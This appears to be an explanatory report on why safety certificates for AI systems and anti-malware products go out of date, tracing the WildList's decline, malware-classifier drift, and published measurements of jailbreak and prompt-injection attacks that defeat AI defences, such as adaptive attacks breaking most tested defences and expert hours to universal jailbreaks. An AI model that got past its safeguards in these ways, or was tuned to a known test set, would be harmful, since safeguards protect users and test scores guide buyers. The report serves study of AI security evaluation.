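# How AI safety certificates go out of date, and what anti-malware testing teaches about it

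## What does a safety certificate claim, and what makes it go out of date?

A safety certificate is a published statement by a tester or auditor that a named version of a product met a stated standard on a stated date. Underwriters Laboratories, the American testing body now known as UL, published its first standard in 1903, for tin-clad fire doors. Anti-malware programs, which find and block hostile software on computers and phones, have carried certificates for more than two decades, and companies that develop artificial intelligence now obtain them too. In both of these newer fields, attackers, usually many at once, are working to defeat the product, and a certificate becomes weaker evidence of the product's present safety each month. In this report, "decay" means that weakening.

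### What the wording covers

Testers tend to word their certificates carefully. AV-TEST, a German test institute, describes its own as confirming that the "tested version" of a program met its standard "at the time of testing". The "tested version" can mean a specific configuration of the program. AV-TEST's published list includes two certificates issued in October 2017 for Total Security 9.2, a program from the vendor Qihoo 360. One covered the program running with detection engines from Avira and Bitdefender, and the other covered it with its default engine. The name, version number and month were the same, but there were two test reports because the detection engines were different.

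Virus Bulletin, a British tester that runs the VB100 certification, takes the same position. It writes in *VB100 for vendors* that a lab "may only make statements about its observations", so a certificate for one edition of a product does not apply to another edition, or to a different company's product built on the same engine.

A certificate also depends on its pass mark, which buyers rarely look up. To pass VB100, a product must catch at least 75% of the malicious files in the test and wrongly flag at most 0.05% of the harmless ones (false positives). A certified product may therefore have missed a quarter of the malware in the test. According to *Certified Security*, a Windows product needs at least 10 points out of 18 to earn AV-TEST's seal, with up to six each for protection, effect on the computer's speed, and usability. Even a product with full marks for protection needs at least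 four more points from the other two categories.

The scope of a test can also make a product look worse than it is. Virus Bulletin (2025) designed VB100 to check only the layer of a product that examines files without running them. Other layers, such as those that watch a program while it runs, stay idle during the test. A product that catches 87.34% of the files may therefore protect its users as well as one that catches 99.5%, and Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs* warn against ranking products by their results.

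A certificate rests on a version, a test, a date and a pass mark. A logo on a box or a website has no room for these, and buyers usually take it to mean "this product is safe". That adds two claims that no tester made: that the product is safe now, and that it is safe against anyone. Announcements encourage this reading. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, agreed to show a badge for certified AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) in its public registry, it described the badge as a way to find providers that "have demonstrated safe, secure, and reliable AI agents". That description is not exactly false, but it leaves out the version and the date. Virus Bulletin describes VB100 much more modestly, as showing a good ability to detect the most common threats without many false alarms.

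### Certificates of process and certificates of performance

The certificates discussed so far certify a product's performance in tests. The other kind certifies how a company is run. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for what ISO calls an AI management system. A company that adopts it must assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, document its decisions and keep improving its procedures. Private certification bodies audit the company against those requirements.

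AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), which adds that the certificate does not guarantee that Anthropic's Claude is safe from misuse or that ChatGPT will answer accurately. The certificate may not even cover the whole company. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explain that the "organisation" can be a single department. Google's certificate covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", so two companies with very different safeguards could both pass.

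These process certificates are the kind that the best-known AI companies hold in 2026, and CEPA's article even calls ISO/IEC 42001 AI's first global trust mark. Certificates for particular AI products are newer and rarer. UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two under its UL 3115 programme in March 2026, for an energy management system from Qcells and a smart-building platform from Omniconn. The announcement says both systems proved robust and reliable, but gives no scores or pass marks.

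AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, falls between the two kinds. A startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched it in 2025. According to *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026), the company tries to make the agent leak data, misuse its tools or produce harmful output, and an auditor then reviews the evidence. Sigman works for Schellman, the first accredited auditor. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security writer Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. If the answer is only "the agent", the certificate probably does not cover what the buyer will use. Zeltser also advises buyers to request the results of the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

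Most measurement of how well AI systems resist attack happens outside certification, in benchmarks and rankings. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a test that first scores a system on ordinary harmful requests, then applies a standard set of jailbreaks (inputs that get an AI system to give help its safeguards should block) and reports the drop in score. MLCommons found that none of 39 models scored as well under attack as on the ordinary test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. These are not certificates, since they have no pass mark, but their results go out of date in the same way.

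A certificate of process goes out of date more slowly because it covers less. It includes no finding about whether any particular attack works, so it stays accurate as long as the company keeps following its procedures, whatever new attacks appear.

### How the products work

An anti-malware program combines several methods. The oldest is the signature, which identifies a known malicious file by a distinctive series of bytes or by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Signatures are quick and precise, but attackers can evade them by altering the file, so vendors added rules that score a file on suspicious features, and behaviour monitoring, which watches running programs for actions such as recording keystrokes. The newest method is the cloud look-up. Microsoft Defender, the anti-malware program built into Windows, first checks a file on the user's device. If it doesn't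 recognise the file, it sends a description of it, or the file itself, to servers that analyse it with larger models. According to Microsoft, Defender can hold back a suspicious file until the result arrives seconds later. Because much of the protection runs on servers, the vendor can change it at any time without changing the version number the user sees.

AI safeguards also come in layers. Developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests by showing it many examples of requests and rewarding the responses they want. The model learns a tendency to refuse, not a list of banned questions, so an odd phrasing can get through where a plain one fails. Many developers also add filters, often smaller models, that check what goes in and what comes out. Some monitor use and have people review outputs that the filters flag. Attackers try to get past these layers with role-play, misdirection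 or requests in code. Test results depend on how many of the layers are switched on. According to the OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* entry, testers can run AILuminate, another MLCommons benchmark, on a bare model or on a full system with its filters. The two results could differ a good deal, even under the same product name.

### Three causes of decay

**Attackers change their methods while the product stays the same.** Malware authors repackage the same program in up to a million forms, according to Virus Bulletin, and common malware families also change over the years. The equivalent for AI systems is a new way of phrasing or splitting up a request. The product's weakness may well have existed on the day of the test, but nobody tested for it because nobody had found it yet.

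**The test becomes known, and companies optimise for it.** After each VB100 test, Virus Bulletin sends the vendor the hashes of the malicious files its product missed, and will supply some of the files on request, so that the vendor can contest mistakes. The vendor can also use the list to write a signature for each file and do nothing else. Virus Bulletin's main defence is to use different malware from test to test. Version 1.4 of its *VB100 Methodology*, an earlier edition, also allowed it to postpone a test if troubleshooting had revealed samples to the vendor. Unlike the other two causes, this one need not make users less protected. The score rises while protection stays the same, so the damage falls mostly on the next certificate, which has the same pass mark as the last one but is weaker evidence that the product protects users.

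**The product is updated.** A certificate applies to one version of a product, which later versions replace. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system's performance is likely to change after deployment, through updates, learning or changed conditions, and that any declaration of assurance must depend on continued checking. Its authors work for the US Department of Defense and research organisations that serve it. The AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully covers shifts in performance when a company retrains a model, and calls this an open challenge. Updates can also improve a product, and anti-malware programs depend on them to stay reliable. An out-of-date certificate therefore doesn't mean that the product has become less safe, only that the certificate is no longer a good guide to whether it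 has.

### Twelve months of an invented certificate

Suppose a developer sells an AI assistant called Larch. In January, a tester sends version 3.1 of it 400 harmful requests, each using a jailbreak known at the time. Larch gives harmful help in response to 12 of them, an attack success rate of 3%. This is below the 5% limit for passing, so the tester issues a certificate.

In April someone discovers that Larch will answer a harmful request if it is split into small pieces over a long conversation, and the trick spreads. The product hasn't changed, so rerunning January's prompts would give exactly the same result as in January. But when the same 400 requests are split up this way, 120 of them succeed.

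By July the developer, who received the twelve successful prompts along with the rest of the test set, has trained Larch on all of them. The tester repeats the January test, finds a single success, and renews the certificate with a much better score. Against the new trick almost nothing has changed. (Strictly speaking this retraining is an update too. The causes rarely come one at a time.)

In October the developer replaces the underlying model with a more capable one and loosens the filters because customers have complained about needless refusals. The new model resists the April trick better. However, some old jailbreaks that the previous model refused now work again, and the new model would fail the January test if anyone reran it.

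| Month | What changed | Successes, January's 400 prompts | Successes, same requests in April's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tester certifies version 3.1 | 12 (3%) | Nobody has tried it |
| April | Attackers find a new method | 12 (3%) | 120 (30%) |
| July | Developer trains on the test | 1 (0.25%) | 118 (29.5%) |
| October | Developer swaps the model and loosens the filters | 34 (8.5%) | 60 (15%) |

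In December the logo is still on Larch's website. Both certificates are still true of the versions the tester examined, but customers can no longer use those versions. The figure a customer would care about is in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, and in real life nobody would have measured it.

### The electrical plug

To certify the design of an electrical plug, a testing body heats the plug, bends its cable and pulls at its pins. Plugs wear out, and a manufacturer may switch to a cheaper plastic, so keeping the certificate valid requires factory inspections and a new test for each new design. But electricity does not adapt to get past insulation, so a plug that withstood 250 volts in the laboratory will withstand 250 volts in a kitchen ten years later, if it is the same plug and in good condition. Publishing the test does no harm either, because a manufacturer who builds a plug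 purely to pass a well-designed heat test has still built a plug that resists heat.

A failure rate also means something different for an AI system than for a plug. A household that buys a plug runs a 3% risk if three in a hundred are faulty. But when three in a hundred jailbreaks work on an AI system, attackers share those three and stop using the rest, so later attacks succeed more than 3% of the time.

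Some AI products fall in between. The energy and building systems that UL Solutions certified in March 2026 probably attract fewer people trying to trick them than a public chatbot does, so the first cause may matter less for them. The third cause still applies. When it launched the UL 3115 programme, UL Solutions pointed to the growing number of products that keep learning, or receive wireless updates, after installation.

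## Why did the standard list of viruses stop measuring protection?

Malware changes, unlike heat or electricity, so testers have to keep deciding which malware to use. From the 1990s until at least 2021, many of them used one shared list, the WildList.

The anti-virus researcher Joe Wells started the list in 1993. Researchers already knew of thousands of viruses, but Wells noticed that only a small share of them infected anyone's computer, while the rest sat in collections. He set out to list the ones "in the wild", meaning those spreading among users. In 1999 the list had two to three hundred viruses, out of more than 43,000 known, according to Bontchev's *The WildList*.

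Testers had a good reason to adopt the list, since missing a virus that nobody encounters does users little harm. By 1999 several testing bodies gave awards to products that caught every virus on the list. One of these was Virus Bulletin's VB100, which for many years had a much stricter rule than it does today. A product had to catch the whole list and raise no false alarms on a large set of clean files.

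### How a virus got onto the list

1. Someone's computer caught the virus, and the owner sent a copy to an anti-virus company.
2. A reporter, a volunteer who usually worked for such a company, waited for the month's report form, filled it in and attached a sample. Only named individuals could report, so nobody could stand in for a reporter who was ill or on holiday.
3. The WildList Organization, which had taken over the work from Wells, checked by hand that the file was working malware.
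4. If at least two reporters had sent in the same virus, it went into the upper part of the list. A virus with one reporter went into the lower part, which testers generally ignored.
5. The organisation published the list, normally once a month, and shared the files from the upper part with the anti-virus industry.

Bontchev worked for a vendor, FRISK Software, and was a WildList reporter. His paper mostly lists the points where this chain failed. One was that users seldom reported a virus that their program removed without trouble. Alan Solomon, who ran another anti-virus company, tested this with Cascade.1701.A, a virus that had vanished from the reports and that some people thought extinct. He released a version of his product that could no longer remove it, and his company suddenly began to receive a lot of reports.

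Users who reported a virus rarely attached a sample. The Groov.A virus uploaded a small file to FRISK's server each time it copied itself. FRISK received several hundred thousand uploads, which Bontchev took as evidence of tens of thousands of infected machines, but he had received only two reports of the virus with a sample. One of the list's directors replied that this didn't matter because Groov.A was on the list anyway. Bontchev wondered how many viruses were infecting "only" thousands of machines and had produced no usable report.

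The two-reporter rule was also weaker than it looked. FRISK had partner companies and distributors around the world, several with their own reporters, so more than one of them could report the same customer's infection to the list.

Bontchev advised buyers to use the test only to rule products out. A product that missed viruses on the list was too poor to consider, but catching them all meant only that a product was worth a closer look.

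### The 2007 audit

Eight years later, Marx and Dessmann (2007), two researchers at AV-Test, went through every WildList from October 1995 to May 2007. In *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, they found that the list had gained an average of about 13 new samples a month. By then, AV-Test was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month.

Those two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because one piece of malware can turn up as thousands of slightly different files. Marx and Dessmann allowed for this and still expected between 100 and 1,000 new entries a month. The difference in what the figures measure doesn't explain the trend as easily. Additions to the list fell from an average of 36 a month in 2005 to 20 a month in early 2007, while AV-Test's monthly intake had grown more than twentyfold since the end of 2004.

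Few of the people named on the list were sending in reports. The May 2007 list named 84 reporters, but only 11 of them reported anything that month. Nine had reported in April, the same number as in October 1995, when the list named only 33 people.

The WildList's definition of eligible malware did more damage than its shortage of reporters. Only malware that copies itself qualified: viruses that infect other files, worms that spread across networks, and later a few bots. In the 1990s, this included most of the malware users encountered. But criminals could make much more money by stealing bank passwords than by spreading worms, and by 2007 they had moved to Trojan horses, which pose as something harmless and do not copy themselves. The vendor Panda Software reported that Trojans made up 83% of new malware in the first half of 2007, and worms 8%. Only one of the ten threats that Microsoft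 reported its desktop products blocking most often that July was eligible for the WildList, so a buyer could not tell from a perfect score whether a product blocked the other nine.

Bontchev criticized the list, but in 1999 he still argued that it should leave Trojans out. That view was defensible then, but it became a bad one within a few years because attackers changed how they operated while the definition stayed the same.

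### Old files that every vendor already had

The May 2007 list covered malware reported that month and came out around 10 July, about 40 days after the month ended. By then, the malware on it was 40 to 70 days old. Some testers waited even longer and used a list that was three months old. Marx and Dessmann quote one test report as saying this was "to give AV companies time for adding detection of all samples". After another 90 days, the oldest files on the May list would be about 160 days old. At the mid-2007 rate, AV-Test would have received 1.2 million new malicious files in the meantime.

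The delay in publishing the list had also grown. In the first four months of 2003, the list came out within a week of the end of the month. From 2005 it usually took about 40 days, and the July 2005 list took 86.

The main problem was that vendors had the test files. The files' age alone might have been tolerable, since old worms circulate for years and products still need to stop them. But the WildList Organization shared its samples with the industry, so each vendor could write a signature for every one before the tester scanned the same files. A vendor that did this on time would score 100%, however well or badly its product handled anything new. A perfect score therefore showed only that the vendor had received and processed a shared collection of files before the deadline. The test could still expose a vendor that had neglected this work or botched an update, but it could hardly separate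 two diligent vendors.

Testers were open about vendors seeing the list in advance. The WildList for one VB100 test came out on 17 June 2015, a week before vendors had to submit their products. Hawes (2016) writes in *VB100 comparative review on Windows 7 Pro 64-bit* that this gave them "ample time to ensure their detection was up to scratch". Many products then scored 100%. Zillya!, a newcomer from Ukraine, caught about 83% of the list and failed. It may have been a weaker product, since it also flagged 25 harmless files, but 83% may also be roughly what a decent new product scores before its vendor has worked through the list.

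Better evidence comes from April 2017, when Virus Bulletin tested 30 products and 28 of them caught the entire WildList. In a side test that did not count towards the award, the same laboratory scanned malware that had appeared in the previous ten days. Grooten (2017), in *VB100 Comparative Review*, published both sets of scores. These are four of the results on Windows 7:

| Product | WildList files caught | Malware up to ten days old caught | VB100 award |
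|---|---|---|---|
| Ikarus anti.virus | 100% | 98.7% | No (12 false alarms) |
| TrustPort Antivirus Sphere | 100% | 98.5% | Yes |
| Emsisoft Anti-Malware | 99.76% | 95.4% | No (6 misses) |
| Vir.IT eXplorer PRO | 100% | 61.2% | Yes |

Vir.IT earned the award despite having the lowest score on fresh malware of the 29 products in the side test. Emsisoft caught over 95% of the fresh malware but failed because of six misses on the WildList. The laboratory ran the main test in three rounds, so those six misses could have been two files missed three times each.

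Marx and Dessmann had suggested a way round the problem in 2007. A tester could keep a copy of each product from the end of May and later run it against the May list. No vendor would have seen the list when the copy was made, so the tester could use the result to answer the question "how well am I really protected?" They admitted that the answer would be of little use while the list was so unrepresentative.

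### Who reported, and who owned the list

Only 10–15% of the listed reporters appeared to be independent experts or ordinary users of anti-virus software. Most worked for vendors. Marx and Dessmann argued, in what they labelled "pure speculation", that a vendor will most likely report malware that its own product already catches, because it could lose a certificate by reporting anything else.

A virus called ColdApe.A sent a taunting email to the editor of Virus Bulletin each time it spread, so by December 1998 the editor knew of hundreds of infected sites. Many of the victims were customers of Network Associates or Symantec. Each company had several WildList reporters, but none of them had reported the virus. Bontchev took this as a sign that some vendors avoided reporting viruses their current product did not detect. This isn't strong evidence, because the two companies may have received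 no samples. Groov.A had infected tens of thousands of machines at a company with no wish to hide the infection, and even that produced only two usable reports. Enex TestLab (2011) wrote that many people in the industry still believed vendors held samples back until they had a fix ready.

The other suspicion was that the WildList's owner had a financial reason to keep the list easy. The organisation also sold certifications, and it could sell more of them if more products passed. A later announcement from AMTSO, an industry body that sets standards for anti-malware testing, calls the list "Verizon's ICSA WildList", and ICSA Labs was one of the main certifiers that used it. Marx and Dessmann argued this from basic economics and gave no example of anyone making the list easier on purpose. Slow forms, volunteer reporters and an old definition would probably have ruined the list even if everyone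 involved had been honest.

### The case for keeping it as a minimum

At an industry workshop in Reykjavik in 2007, almost everyone agreed that the WildList no longer measured how well a product protects its users. Randy Abrams of the vendor ESET reported this in Virus Bulletin's magazine that June. A month later, *The wild WildList* (Landesman, 2007) replied in the same magazine that the list was "more pertinent than ever".

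Landesman conceded most of the WildList's faults. It left out Trojans, local outbreaks that only one reporter had submitted, and threats that products handled too easily for anyone to report. She defended it as a sign of which vendors could be trusted. Fraudsters were selling fake scanners that displayed false infection warnings, then charging people to remove malware that did not exist. Ordinary buyers could not tell these scanners from real ones. To score well on the WildList, a vendor had to earn enough credibility to join the industry's exchange of samples and then process those samples, which a fraudster would not do.

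This is a good argument. Landesman agreed with the critics that a pass showed a vendor had taken part in sample sharing and kept up with it, but considered that worth certifying. *A commitment to quality and reliability* (Hawes, 2008) took a similar line for Virus Bulletin, describing the VB100 as a regular measure of vendors' "competence, reliability and credibility", which are qualities of a company rather than of its product.

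The test wasn't always easy to pass, either. eWeek reported that 17 of 37 products failed to earn the VB100 on Windows Vista Service Pack 1, including programs from McAfee, Sophos and Trend Micro. When Microsoft's OneCare failed in 2007, it met with "widespread derision", according to *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem* (Seltzer, 2008). But the test allowed no misses and no false alarms, so a product could fail over a single file, and a failure could also mean very little. Bontchev's view that the test is informative in only one direction therefore seems too generous to it.

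Having any minimum also created a danger that vendors would treat it as their target. Bontchev reported that one major vendor had publicly promised to concentrate on the listed viruses and treat all the others as secondary.

The strongest technical argument for the list was that somebody had checked every file. Harley (2010), writing for ESET, thought the list kept some value for this reason, and warned testers not to assume that a file is malicious just because a reputable source classifies it that way. Later that year, Harley and Lee reported that most mainstream testers had supplemented or replaced WildList testing with tests that run live malware, and that some vendors had withdrawn from tests that relied heavily on the list. They attributed the list's problems to an overstretched organisation that had not adjusted to the malware of the new century. They also asked whether dropping the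 list meant giving up on validated samples. This was a fair worry, because a handful of people who can check 20 new files a month by hand cannot check thousands a day.

### The Real-Time Threat List

In 2013, AMTSO launched a replacement, the Real-Time Threat List (RTTL), a continuously updated store of malware files with notes on how common each one is and where it came from. Vendors, testers, national computer emergency teams and other researchers contribute to it. AMTSO gives each tester a daily quota of files that nobody else receives for the first 24 hours.

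This design dealt with several of the faults that Marx and Dessmann had found. Malware no longer has to copy itself to qualify. Files arrive every day, so a tester can use them within hours instead of months. People outside the anti-malware business can contribute directly. The 24-hour window addressed the worst problem by giving testers a day to use files that AMTSO has not yet passed on to the vendors under test.

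Even during this window, whoever submitted a file already has it, and other vendors may have found it elsewhere. AMTSO (2025) reported that about 30% of the new threats in the RTTL had appeared there before any other source. That is an achievement, but it implies that around 70% were already known elsewhere.

Vendors also remain important suppliers. AMTSO encourages each member to contribute at least 200 malicious files a day in return for full access, and a vendor can contribute only files it has recognised as malicious. Malware that every vendor misses can still reach the store through the emergency teams, but it is less likely to be included, as was also true of the WildList.

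Speed also made samples harder to check. The RTTL receives about 75,000 new files a month. AMTSO counts about 90% of them as verified malicious, so testers have to weed out the rest. Under the rules it was using in early 2021, Virus Bulletin scanned each file with several anti-virus engines, went by the consensus, and checked doubtful files manually. This is practical, but it comes close to the shortcut Harley warned against, and it may favour malware that most products already recognise.

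### What became of the WildList and the VB100

Virus Bulletin never switched its certificate from the WildList to the RTTL. In version 1.0 of its written rules, the RTTL supplied files only for the side test. Version 1.1 replaced the requirement for a perfect score with an allowance to miss 0.5% of the malware, which Virus Bulletin expected to mean 12 to 16 files. It also made the RTTL the fallback if the WildList was unavailable. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 certification report* (2021) shows that products were still tested against the latest WildList in February 2021, fourteen years after the audit.

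In version 1.3 of the rules, Virus Bulletin replaced the list with a set of 1,000 to 2,000 malicious files that it had recently acquired. That version also made a certificate lapse when the product's last pass was 180 days old, or after two failures in a row. Version 1.4 replaced the single pass mark of 99.5% with grades from A+ to F and set the present minimum of 75%.

Under the plan for 2026, Virus Bulletin tests each product every three months by default and warns the vendor at least ten days ahead. The vendor can submit an updated version before the test starts, but no longer has a published list to prepare for. Perfect scores may have become less routine. Emsisoft reported that its product caught 1,843 of 1,891 malicious files (97.46%) in one recent test under the current rules. That result earned an A but would have failed under version 1.3.

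The WildList ended some time after February 2021. AMTSO created a successor, the ThreatList, and invited the old WildList reporters to join it. AMTSO's *ThreatList License Agreement* (2023) promised "a broad and objective repository of malware samples". The ThreatList was open to approved participants outside AMTSO's membership. Volunteers managed it, just as volunteers had reported for the WildList. After trials in 2024 and 2025, AMTSO halted the project and planned to move its main features into the RTTL.

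## How fast do test results for AI systems go out of date?

Vendors could score 100% on the WildList because they had the files in advance. Researchers who build malware detectors with machine learning have accidentally given their detectors a similar advantage, and have since measured how much it inflated their scores. These detectors have a longer record of measured decline in performance than any other kind of AI system.

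### Malware classifiers

Developers train a malware classifier on thousands of files labelled malicious or harmless, and it learns patterns that separate the two. They then test it on files they held back, usually chosen at random. If the collection runs from 2014 to 2016, a random split puts files from all three years in both the training set and the test set.

A random split makes the test easier than real use because malware comes in families of closely related files. The classifier has probably trained on a relative of almost every malicious file in the test, but in real use it would also meet families that did not exist when its training ended. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the difference in *TESSERACT*, using two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps, about a tenth of them malicious. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine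 precision (P), the share of flagged apps that are malicious, with recall (R), the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), and a perfect score is 1.

| How the researchers divided the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Newer apps for training, older apps for the test | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Older apps for training, newer apps for the test | 0.58 | 0.32 |

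Only the bottom row resembles real use. The middle row is close to testing an updated product on last year's test set. DREBIN scores 0.18 higher in the middle row than in the bottom row, and MaMaDroid 0.17 higher, although the comparison is loose because the test files differ.

Test scores also depend on the share of malicious files in the test set. MaMaDroid's developers reported an F1 of up to 0.99, from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious. Estimates of the malicious share of Android apps in general range from 6% to about 19%. When 90% of a test set is malicious, a program that flags every app gets an F1 of about 0.95, because it catches all the malware and is right nine times out of ten. Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on such a mix and kept the files in time order. It scored 0.96 on a test set with the same mix and 0.30 on one with a realistic mix.

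A single score for two years also hides when the decline happens. The researchers therefore proposed a measure called Area Under Time (AUT). The tester works out a score *f* for each month, averages each pair of neighbouring months, and then averages the results. For *N* months:

AUT = [1/(*N* − 1)] × Σ [*f*(month *k*) + *f*(month *k* + 1)]/2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

Suppose detector A scores 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30 in its first four months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, so its AUT is 0.60. Detector B scores 0.75, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.65, so its AUT is 0.70. B is the better detector over the four months because it declines less, but A would have ranked higher in a test run only in the first month.

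Something similar happened with the real classifiers. Over 24 months, a deep-learning classifier had an AUT of 0.64, DREBIN 0.58, and MaMaDroid 0.32, although MaMaDroid had looked like the best of the three from the scores in the original papers. DREBIN did better than the deep-learning classifier for the first few months and then fell behind. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, tested several ways of delaying the decay.

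Recent work still finds that malware detectors tend to do worse on newer files. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 detectors on most of a set of about 750,000 Windows files from 2017 or earlier. It tested each detector on a random selection of the remaining files, then on about 126,000 files dated from January 2019 to April 2022. The best detector, EMBER GBDT, fell from an F1 of 0.99 to 0.78. MalConv had matched it on the old files but fell to 0.52, and another detector fell from 0.78 to 0.03. Only one of the 30 did better on the newer files, and its F1 on the old ones was only 0.27.

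EMBER GBDT uses file features that human experts chose, while the other detectors learn from the raw bytes. Some of the raw-byte detectors that performed best on newer files split each file into chunks and take a vote across the chunks. Ponte and colleagues suggest that this gives more weight to the file's header, which changes less over the years than the code and data after it.

The decline was uneven. The performance of the six detectors that held up best over time rose and fell from one four-month period to the next, which makes it hard to work out an expiry date for a certificate. Forged file dates and small samples may explain some of this variation. The newer files also came from a different collection, so part of the overall drop may not be due to age.

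Ponte and colleagues criticise Area Under Time for ignoring how many files each period contains. If the example above had 1,000 files in each of the first three months and only 20 in the fourth, Detector A's drop to 0.30 would be based on just those 20 files. *EXE-Bench* weights each period by its number of files, which would give A about 0.70 and B about 0.72. This is statistically sensible, but if most of the files are from the early months, the weighted score mostly reflects those months, when decay has hardly begun.

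None of these detectors received updates during the tests, so the figures describe what happens to a certified version without updates. Commercial products do receive updates, and customers who install them should do better.

### Published defences, attacked again

Nobody seems to have published a comparable curve for language models, showing how one unchanged system fares against a fresh batch of attacks each month. The nearest equivalent is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which retested 12 defences that had done well in their developers' own tests. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the AI system will read, such as an email.

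Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences using adaptive attacks, which change in response to how the defence behaves. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, and none proved robust. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep the model focused on what the user asked for. As few as 1% of attacks succeeded against them in a static test, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks did. For Meta SecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters in the study let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 participants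 collectively succeeded in every scenario. On a subset of those scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time.

Most of this gap was there from the start. Meta SecAlign came out in July 2025 and the retest in October, so attackers had hardly any time to develop new methods. The 2% was never a good estimate of what a determined attacker could do. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers commonly test new defences with a fixed collection of prompts that worked on earlier models. Such a test set is already old on the day of the test, so a certificate based on it would be out of date when issued.

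Nasr and colleagues deliberately made the retest hard to pass. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in some tests the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which an outsider might not be able to see. They tested whether each defence could be broken and did not measure how difficult it was. A defence that takes an expert a week to break is much more useful than one that takes a minute, but both would fail this test.

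### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how hard AI systems are to jailbreak. Its red team, the staff who play the attacker, records how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across most harmful requests in a subject area. Published times appear in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the red team (Davies, 2025), and in The Decoder's coverage of a 2026 test.

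| System | Type of request | Expert time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading system, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | AISI |
| Leading system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | AISI |
| One system described in the talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same system | Other harmful content | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Malicious hacking | 6 hours | The Decoder |

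The first two rows show an improvement of about forty times. AISI attributes this to extra layers of protection, including better safety training and filters that monitor conversations as they happen, and to more effort by developers to find and fix jailbreaks. Yet AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Once jailbroken, the systems gave forbidden information with about the same accuracy as a similar model with no safeguards.

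A simple pass or fail would lose most of this information. If the standard were "experts cannot break it", both systems in the first two rows would fail, and the developer of the better one would get no credit. If the standard were "it resists jailbreaks that are already public", the earlier system would fail, because the expert used a publicly known weakness. The later one might well pass, because breaking it took a new jailbreak. Its certificate would be accurate even though an expert could still get round the safeguards in a working day.

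The times also vary widely between systems released at about the same time. Davies said that the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to break and those from others about five hours. More capable models were not much better protected. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences in protection mostly to how much work each company has done on its safeguards.

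The GPT-5.5 result is the most recent in the table, but its published figure of six hours describes safeguards that OpenAI had already changed. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. It's hard to say whether six hours continues the trend. AISI had found most systems much easier to break outside biology, so six hours for hacking may be real progress even though it is less than seven.

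Expert hours are an imperfect measure of how safe a system is. AISI's testers can have help that outsiders lack. For an earlier exercise on biological misuse, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. A novice without this help would probably need far longer. But in February 2026 AISI announced an automated method of producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the work, expert hours will become a less useful measure.

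### The MLCommons benchmark

Testing with MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark is cheaper and easier to repeat. MLCommons calls the drop in a system's score under attack the Resilience Gap. If a system responds safely to 95% of harmful requests in the ordinary test and to 70% once the jailbreaks are added, its gap is 25 percentage points. A system with a smaller gap can still be less safe. One that goes from 60% to 58% has a gap of two points but does worse on both tests.

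Developers see a separate practice set for the ordinary test but not the official prompts, so they cannot simply train on the questions. However, the jailbreaks MLCommons uses are already public and widely known, so a developer can collect them and train against them. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, from MLCommons, counts 59,624 prompts across the organization's whole family of tests. The WildList never had nearly as many entries, but a large number of prompts doesn't help much if the jailbreaks applied to them are all familiar.

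The Resilience Gap is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of a system's vulnerability, because it measures only attacks that anyone can look up. A system with a small gap may still be vulnerable to a new attack, the only kind that worked on the better-defended system in AISI's comparison.

The latest version of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark is 0.5, which MLCommons still listed as a draft in June 2026. *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which reports the results for text prompts, lists three systems as Very Good and none as Excellent, the top grade. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so buyers cannot use the results to choose a product, though developers and researchers can learn something from them.

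### Two ways an old test set misleads

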